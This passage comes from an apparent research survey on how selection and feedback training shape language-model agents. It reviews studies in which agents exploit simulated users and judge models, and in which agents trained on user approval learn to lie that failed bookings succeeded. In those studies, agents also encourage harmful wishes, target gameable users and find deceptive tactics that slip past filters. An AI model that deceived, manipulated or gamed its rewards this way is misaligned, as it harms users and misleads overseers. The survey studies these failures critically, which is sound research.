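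A rating system estimates each adapter's skill from its results against members of the other group. Every ten training steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group, which in the main experiment means one of the four teachers and one of the four students. The replacements are mutated or crossed copies of highly rated adapters. In separate tests, new adapters took 10 to 20 steps to perform about as well as their parents, so some in the main experiment may not have caught up by the next replacement.

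Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with a single agent that wrote and solved its own problems. They gave every adapter the same amount of training as that agent.

| Test | Single agent | Mean of the population |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent competition programming) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 59.4% | 69.8% |

The single agent scored higher in training than the population but lower on outside tests, because it had learned to write easy problems and solved nearly all of them. By step 100, these problems included programs that just multiplied a number by three. In the population, students' success rates rose and fell as the teachers found harder problems.

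Copying and mutation may have contributed little to this gain. One teacher and one student, without a larger population to select from, already beat the single agent on most tests, and Castanyer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to separating the two roles. They leave open whether the method works with less reliable checks. It is therefore uncertain whether it would work in conversation, where a judge model or simulated user usually has to replace the program that checks answers.

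### Debaters selected for persuasion or for truth

Reedi and colleagues studied how the fitness score affects what evolves. In their system, DebateQD, two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge model sees only the debate and picks an answer.

The population starts with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven categories, including rationality, flattery, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the program deletes the worse half of each category and a language model writes replacements. In the category for deliberately inept persuasion, the program deletes the better half instead. Selection within categories prevents one style from taking over the population.

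Reedi and colleagues ran the system with two kinds of fitness. For persuasion, a prompt's rating rises when it wins debates, whether or not its answer is correct. For truth, two prompts form a team, and their rating rises when the judge picks the correct answer. They then measured the generalisation gap, the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on new ones. The table gives the gap in percentage points for models of three sizes, measured in billions of weights.

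| Training questions | 7 billion: persuasion / truth | 32 billion: persuasion / truth | 72 billion: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion gave the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by as much as 13.9 points. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade teaches reasoning that transfers better, because a debater must give reasons as well as an answer.

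A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers to the training questions, so it has less opportunity to fit them. A small gap can also mean that a prompt learned little from those questions. Accuracy on new questions is the better test, and the prompts selected for persuasion often, but not always, equalled or beat the others on it. The largest difference between the gaps came from runs with only three training questions. The experiment also changed more than the fitness score, because the mutation instructions were to make prompts more persuasive in one case and teams more truthful in the other.

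Even if selecting prompts for persuasion does generalise better, it can reward dishonest methods. In a run with the smallest model, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. One of the first deception prompts was just "You lie". Later ones told the debater to pose as a leading authority and stress an overwhelming consensus. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion alone as the goal.

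The prompts also grew longer. In a run with the largest model, rationality prompts went from about 10 words to more than 200. Detailed instructions may have won more debates, or the judge may have preferred the longer arguments they produced. The language model that wrote the mutations may also have lengthened the prompts regardless of which prompts won. A population from which prompts were deleted at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

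### Selection without feedback in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a population. Each of their markets had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as "What is (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)?", and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. The markets differed in what else they charged:

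- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, and wrong answers cost nothing.

Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a mutated copy of one of the five survivors that had earned the most per round. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round of that condition, the program removed two agents at random and copied randomly chosen ones. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

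Nobody told the agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory and received no feedback, unlike bidding agents in other work that revise their own instructions. The model that wrote the mutations was not given the payment rule either. The agents therefore could not plan to earn more, so any adaptation to the market had to come from selection.

Most of the early agents fell short of breaking even under the payment rules. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the first agents were right 37% of the time. In the token market, an agent could use at most 100 tokens per answer without losing money, but the first agents used about 309.

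| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy rose to 94% in the market that fined agents for errors, but fell to 10% in the market that charged them for tokens, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The prompts that evolved in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Those in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents in the token market were usually wrong because multiplying five-digit numbers without writing down any steps is hard for a language model.

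In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even though removal was random, so a comparison with the first round is not enough. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out a mutation bias. The model may tend to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt for an arithmetic service.

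If so, mutation might account for up to about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Its share is probably smaller, because mutation had fewer chances to act in that market, which replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome the bias. Final accuracy there was 57 points below the neutral condition's, but only 27 points below its own first-round level.

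Compared with the neutral condition, selection significantly raised accuracy in the accuracy market and lowered both accuracy and token use in the other market. Token use was also higher in the accuracy market, but not significantly (p = 0.212).

The loss of lineages is further evidence of selection. With random removal, only 6.7 of the original 20 lineages survived on average, because an agent can disappear before it is copied. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate, but only 1.3 lineages survived on average. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. This reduces the population's diversity, and any harmless peculiarity in that founder's prompt could spread along with the prompt's brevity.

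### Traits that nobody scores

The collapse in accuracy is a correlated response, meaning that selecting agents that wrote less also selected agents that got more answers wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong when survival was random, so it came from the way the model solves arithmetic, not from the markets.

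The earlier formula, which multiplies selection intensity, correlation and standard deviation, also gives the size of such an effect. If length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 and copies inherited both traits in full, keeping only the briefest quarter of a population would lower accuracy by about one standard deviation in one round.

The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which the link between writing and accuracy was already well known, so applying the result to conversation is an inference. Suppose the online shop penalizes its agents for using tokens and scores them on the final state of the database. Some variants warn customers that a refund takes ten days, or admit when they are unsure. These sentences use tokens without changing the database. If the number of warnings has a correlation of −0.5 with fitness,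 keeping the top quarter of agents would reduce the average number of warnings by about 0.64 standard deviations in one round, even if no agent aimed to mislead customers.

A correlated response can also be beneficial. If agents that check the order carefully also explain their decisions better, selecting for correct orders would improve the explanations too. Whether selection for one trait improves or worsens another depends on how the traits vary together in the language model, which cannot be determined from the scoring rule.

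A developer could look for such effects by measuring honesty, patience or admissions of uncertainty in the first population and calculating how each correlates with fitness. The developer could then run a second population with random removal to see whether mutation was changing the same traits. In DarwinTOD, the instructions for writing the first strategies already include a request for fewer turns, so pressure to be brief exists in conversational systems. Ten experts rated its evolved strategies highly for safety, but they did not rate the strategies from before evolution, so the ratings do not establish whether safety changed.

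## Agents that exploit their simulated users, from 2024

Agents in the token market lost accuracy as a side effect of writing less. An agent can also score higher by taking advantage of whatever produces its score. In the online shop, what it exploits depends on how the developers measure success:

- If a program checks the final database, an agent can word its questions so that the simulated customer gives away more than a real one would.
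- If the simulated customer rates the conversation, an agent can announce a refund that never went through.
- If a judge model reads the transcript, an agent can pad its replies with whatever the judge tends to reward.

A question that works only because of a simulator's habits will stop working with people. But a false announcement may also please real customers until they check their bank accounts and find that it was untrue.

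### Training with a predictable simulator

In *LOGIGEN*, researchers at Baidu looked for agents that exploit the simulated user's replies. Their agents handle tasks such as booking business travel, and a program rewards them for bringing a database closer to its correct final state. Flattery cannot change this reward, but an agent may find wording that gets the simulated user to volunteer a hint, and so reach the correct state without learning to deal with less helpful customers.

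The researchers trained two agents from the same language model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user for both, but at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. At each step the model gives every possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible words, and one scores a point higher. At a temperature of 1.0 the model picks it 73% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. At 0.1, the simulated user therefore responds to the same message in nearly the same way every time, and a trick that works once keeps working.

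Training at 0.1 produced higher rewards, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked around steps 600–700 and then fell sharply, although its training reward stayed high. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

The agent trained at 0.1 did not score lower when DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator it was trained with, played the customer in the test. An agent that learns to exploit its training simulator's quirks can keep its score with that simulator even as its true quality falls. GPT-4.1 makes similar demands on the agent but probably shares fewer of those quirks, so testing with it exposed the decline.

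A more predictable user is also easier to serve, so the higher training reward alone would not have been evidence of exploitation. Even the later decline does not show exactly what the agent learned. The researchers infer exploitation from the curves and show no conversations in which the agent extracts a hint. The agent may instead have adapted so closely to one way of speaking that it performed badly with another.

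A developer could stop training when the agent's score with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user peaks. An unbiased final test would then need a third simulator, because the developer would have used the GPT-4.1 score to help choose which version to keep. The main LOGIGEN result, a rise from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-Bench, came from a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also played the user in training. That training used a temperature of 1.0, which varies the simulator's wording but cannot remove weaknesses that persist however the wording changes.

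### Winning the user's approval

Many conversations have no database to check the outcome against, so a developer may reward the agent for satisfying the user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an agent's errors, and that the agent can then learn to win approval instead of completing the task. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how far agents can go to win approval. Companies have good reason to train on users' thumbs-up ratings, which cost nothing to collect.

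The researchers built four environments, with one or two agent replies per conversation.

| Environment | What the simulated user rewards | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | A booking that seems to be going well | To hide that the booking tool had failed |
| Action advice | A good experience after doing something risky | To leave out the risks |
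| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training repeated the following steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The agent holds 160 conversations, starting from situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the agent's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program labels the ten conversations with the highest ratings "thumbs up" and the ten with the lowest "thumbs down", and ignores the rest.
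4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization adjusts the agent's weights to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

This is strong selection among conversations rather than agents. Keeping the top sixteenth gives a selection intensity of about 1.97, compared with 1.27 for the top quarter.

The agent started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour, which became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem is considering stealing medicine from her pharmacy to sell, and wants reassurance. The trained agent calls the plan clever and describes the theft as a temporary loan. It advises her to watch the inventory and replace exactly what she takes, so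 that nobody notices.

In booking assistance, a user might ask for three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The agent calls a booking tool, which always returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather, or it kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book.

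### Targeting the 2% who reward harm

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. That assumption is reasonable for booking, where no user can see the failed tool call, but many people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward an agent for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy talk runs with a mixture of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that an agent could win their approval by harmful means. The agent sees a short profile of each user. A gameable user's profile includes a trait such as following suggestions without question, while other profiles describe independent people.

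Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. A batch of 160 conversations would include about three gameable users on average, but if a harmful reply delights one of them, that conversation can easily be among the ten the program labels "thumbs up".

The profiles matter because harmful replies pay only if the agent can tell users apart. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the agent can see. If a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by $G$ and lowers another user's by $L$, it raises the expected rating when

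$$qG > (1-q)L$$

If $G$ and $L$ are equal, $q$ must exceed one half. When 2% of users are gameable, there are 49 other users for each gameable one, so a useful cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The traits in the profiles easily exceed this ratio because the researchers had them written for one group or the other.

Agents can also learn to identify gameable users from cues that don't mention vulnerability. In a further test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned to use this preference to tell them apart. It learned faster than when the profiles described gullible people, perhaps because such descriptions make a safety-trained model more careful. Ofria's digital organisms similarly used a meaningless difference between inputs to recognise when they were being tested and change their behaviour.

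In another test, half the users were gameable, and both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the agent could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. That is a ratio of 3.75, far below the 49 required by the calculation when only 2% of users are gameable. Targeting a small minority therefore probably needs clearer cues than these conversations provided.

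Average scores reveal little of this. If 2% of users are gameable and an agent harms all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations are fine, and a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harm. The average rating also rises, because gameable users like the replies they get. General tests can miss the behaviour completely if their questions lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The agent trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

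### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the agents scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the agents had become safer.

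They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a limit of 2
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations added to the "thumbs down" examples

The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and combining their strengths did not always help. In therapy conversations and political questions, they removed much of the harmful material, but the agent could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

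In booking assistance, filtering stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. The filter missed many of these conversations, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. A filter like this removes the tactics it detects, but the user's ratings still favour any it misses.

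Having the trained agent write out its reasoning before replying almost never stopped it from giving a harmful reply either. It usually wrote that encouragement would be good for the user, although training had not rewarded any written reasoning. These observations come from selected examples and a prompt that strongly pushed the agent to examine its motives, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

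Checking conversations like those used in training detected problems better than general tests did, at least for overt harm. GPT-4o-mini could recognise most of it in therapy talk and political questions, but usually only the developer has access to such conversations. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists newer approaches that add a reward designed to reduce deception or use signals from a model's self-monitoring.

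### Tests on other models

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the users were gameable. A separate judge model scored how harmful the replies were, and the researchers compared the scores for gameable and other users.

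Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and the difference in harm. They targeted them more in action advice and political questions, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find out why, the researchers made action advice more like therapy talk in stages. Telling the agent it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those for therapy talk only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to be more careful when a prompt clearly signals risk, but also better at noticing that a user is looking for approval.

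Safety training helped in therapy conversations. Two models without it, each with about seven billion parameters, targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. But good behaviour before training with simulated users did not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Three versions of Qwen1.5 initially showed no difference in harm between gameable and other users, yet the one with four billion parameters ended up worse than two smaller versions.

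The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same message, so a harmful reply can affect training only if the model writes one for that user. Williams and colleagues' method picks extremes from many conversations, so a rare harmful reply is more likely to be among the training examples.

All of these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. The results show that the problem is not limited to one model, but they don't show how today's strongest models would respond to the same training.

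### Were the vulnerable users built in?

An obvious objection is that the agent learned to harm simulated users because the researchers had designed those users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that always lead to good experiences. Their numbers therefore don't measure how often an agent would harm real users.

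However, the agents did not have to cause harm to earn high ratings. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user questions raised ratings in therapy talk and action advice, and that larger models could earn high ratings in therapy talk with much less harmful replies. Harmful replies also earned high ratings, and the agents learned to give them despite safety training.

Anyone who cannot see the failed tool call may give a good rating to a false confirmation, so the booking result does not depend on unusually gullible users. Assuming that the tool always fails gives the agent a reason to lie more often, but a real tool that fails only sometimes would still give it a reason on those occasions.

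There is also evidence that people reward some of the same behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, though this alone does not show that user ratings caused the flattery. Williams and colleagues cite a more direct test by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and programming questions.

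The objection applies most strongly to the 2% result, which relies on profiles that separate the two groups almost perfectly. Real users may be harder to classify, although an agent that remembers months of conversations with a user could have plenty of cues. Measuring the risk would require data on how often real users reward harmful replies and how well an agent can predict which ones will.

### Keeping the user in the conversation

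Approval does not have to take the form of a rating. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, reward a companion agent when its simulated user wants to keep talking. They fitted the simulated user to conversations between players and characters in an online game. After each of the agent's messages, it gives a probability $P$ of ending the conversation, and the agent's immediate reward is

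$$r = 1 - \min(2\alpha P, 1)$$

The factor $\alpha$ starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every ten training steps, so the user becomes harder to please. With $P = 0.2$, the reward is 0.60 at the start and 0.52 when $\alpha$ reaches 1.2. The training method looks several turns ahead along branching versions of the conversation, so it can also favour a message that helps only in later turns.

Peng and colleagues warn that an agent could prolong conversations by asking repetitive questions or pressing the user to stay. They therefore prompt the agent not to use empty phrases such as "Wait" and "Don't rush" to hold the user's attention.

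The human evaluation gives some reason for concern, because conversations grew longer after this training without the experts finding the agent more engaging. The average length rose from 3.91 to 5.23 exchanges with the simulated user, and from 4.53 to 4.95 with five experts. GPT-5 rated the new agent as more engaging (3.82 against 3.70 out of 4), but the experts did not (2.77 against 2.79). The agent's overall human score rose from 3.24 to 3.36, but Peng and colleagues included conversation length in this average. Without length, it rose only from 2.92 to 2.97. The experts' conversations do not show that the agent used empty tactics to keep them talking.

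A simulated user can also discourage deception by checking the agent's claims. In one example, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO says it has written down the user's office address. The user asks where the office is, the agent dodges the question, and the user ends the conversation. The users in booking assistance could not catch the agent this way.

### Writing for the judge

A model in training can also exploit a judge model. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) encountered this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, where they trained a model to play the human side of everyday conversations. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 possible next messages. A judge compared them with what the person actually said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the same information.

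The average score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before writing. But both versions were worse than the original model at predicting what people would say. They gave the real messages a lower probability, with by far the largest drop in the version that reasoned. Two annotators also blindly compared 100 messages from each model with the real ones. The original model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the models trained with the judge won none.

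The trained models wrote long monologues, repeated details, asked needless questions and copied earlier messages word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, which gave the judge more chances to find a match. The completeness score probably encouraged this padding, because it penalized missing information but not unnecessary additions.

Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model found new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. Training with Opus 4.5 was too expensive, so it is unknown whether the model would have found other tricks that worked on it.

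Before training, the researchers compared three possible judges, including Opus and the small one they went on to use, with human scores on 50 examples. They report the correlation with human scores only for Opus, where it was above 0.5 on both criteria. The small judge's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Opus's, but this does not guarantee that the small judge agreed with people. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The check also used ordinary messages, not the strange ones that the model learned to write during training.

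Training directly on the real messages avoided the problem. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also found that rewarding similarity to a real reply does not necessarily make simulated replies harder to distinguish from a person's. If developers still need a judge, a simpler score may limit padding. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Echo-N1, a system whose reward models write out their reasoning and then give a score of either 0 or 1. Padding a reply that already passes earns nothing more, but a trick that turns a failure into a pass still earns the full reward.

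## Competition for simulated audiences and deception, from 2025

The booking agent trained by Williams and colleagues learned to lie without any competitor. When two agents compete for the same customer, a false claim can also take a sale from an honest agent, which then leaves fewer copies. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such competition will make deceptive AI common. Experiments with simulated buyers, voters and clients have added evidence since 2025.

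### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply from 2025, describe the argument roughly as follows:

1. There are many AI systems, and they differ from one another.
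2. Some do better than others, and developers keep and copy their features more often. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection therefore hold.
3. Programs copy themselves far faster than animals reproduce, so selection can change them quickly.
4. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example between relatives or where favours are returned, and Hendrycks expects these to be missing between people and much more capable AI systems.

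Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. The conditions are only a minimum, and processes that meet them can differ greatly in other ways. Typically in nature, variation comes from small random changes, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and can partly foresee the results.

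Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. A breeder decides which animals are fit to reproduce and can choose the docile ones, so selection does not have to favour aggression. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could make very capable AI systems selfish and dangerous if those systems reproduced without human supervision, or "went feral".

The online shop's developers breed its agents by choosing which variants to copy. Whether the agents become deceptive depends on whether deception raises their scores.

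### Breeding and blind selection

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI that can evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them.

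The three researchers think breeding gives less protection than Boudry and Friederich suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes several of their objections. One is that even if a company selects docile models, the platforms that use them may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many people with different aims, and that any harm would come from what those people wanted, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

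Müller and his co-authors also argue that breeding cattle for milk does not make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect how easy AI is to control. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since they now play far better than any person and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program has no customer to mislead, so it is weak evidence about agents that earn their scores by influencing people.

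Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

The disagreement about deception matters most for conversational agents. Boudry argues that language models appear deceptive only because they continue patterns in text written by people. Once a model is in use, how well it deceives people does not affect how many copies of it are made. To show that deception had evolved, one would need to see heritable deceptiveness help agents outcompete honest ones over many generations in the environment that selects them.

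This is a reasonable standard, and the shop could meet it. If its simulated customers rate each conversation, variants that falsely announce refunds can leave more copies, which inherit the habit. This is breeding by Boudry's definition. The developers may want honest agents, but deception can still spread because the ratings reward it.

Control over reproduction would therefore not be enough. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. The shop's developers already have that control over their variants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but call for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls.

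### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, speeches for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles in training and another 1,024 in testing. Training worked as follows:

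1. The model reads a product description, biography or article and writes two messages about it. Its instructions are to be persuasive while staying true to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, write down their thoughts and choose one. GPT-4o mini plays all of them, using short biographies that include film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The program keeps the more popular message, discards the other and trains the model to make messages like the winner more likely.

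This is rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a version that they call text feedback, which trains the model to predict what the simulated people thought. It minimises

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a) - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where $a$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_y$ is the winner, $t_i$ are the thoughts of person $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a text. Without the sum, this is rejection fine-tuning.

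Keeping the better of two messages has a selection intensity of about 0.56, much lower than the 1.97 Williams and colleagues applied to conversations.

After training, each model's messages competed with those of its untrained version. The table shows how often the trained model won, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
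|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked every message. It judged whether sales pitches involved conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. It flagged "disinformation" when a message contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. It counted a message as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back", which can be objectionable without being false. It also judged whether posts encouraged unsafe or illegal behaviour.

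| Share of messages flagged | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections, populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
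| Social media, disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. In one example, an untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After text feedback, the pitch promised soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, a post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

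### How large were the increases?

In their abstract, whose figures stayed the same when the paper went to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different versions of Llama. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 percentage points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The election figures combine results from Llama and Qwen. Llama gained 4.9 points in vote share, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

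The 14.0% rise also amounts to only about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 from the Llama trained with text feedback. Two of the three checks found no difference, so this result is weak evidence that training made Llama's sales pitches more deceptive.

Qwen's misrepresentation increased by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, but that was a rise of only about five pitches. Its sales hardly changed, so it can't be an example of a model selling more by being less honest.

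The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. Text feedback raised the number of posts with invented figures from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, an increase of 188.6%, and the posts won 57.5% of their contests. With Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57 even though its posts also became more popular, so invented figures were not necessary to win over this audience.

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 messages for each question. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 18 of the 20 for four of the questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This is reasonable agreement, but only ten messages in each set were negative examples. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, ten examples would usually not reveal it, yet the error would add about ten flagged pitches per 1,024, which is more than the untrained Qwen's total.

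El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Trained models again won more often, but flagged messages increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased in every version, while unsafe encouragement fell in three of the four. GPT-4o mini simulated this audience too, so the test varied the personas but not the underlying model.

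The comparison with untrained models also leaves the cause uncertain. Training a model on its own messages may change its style no matter which messages the program keeps. A control with randomly chosen messages, like the random removal in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, would separate this effect from the effect of the audience's choices.

The simulated audience could not look up the product or article either. El and Zou note that real users may know more and punish invented claims, which could reduce the effect. They also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two.

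### Bidders that revise their strategies

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language-model bidders compete for a contract. Each has access to its own true abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client sees only what the bidders write. An auditor compares the bidders' statements with the truth but does not affect who wins. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor.

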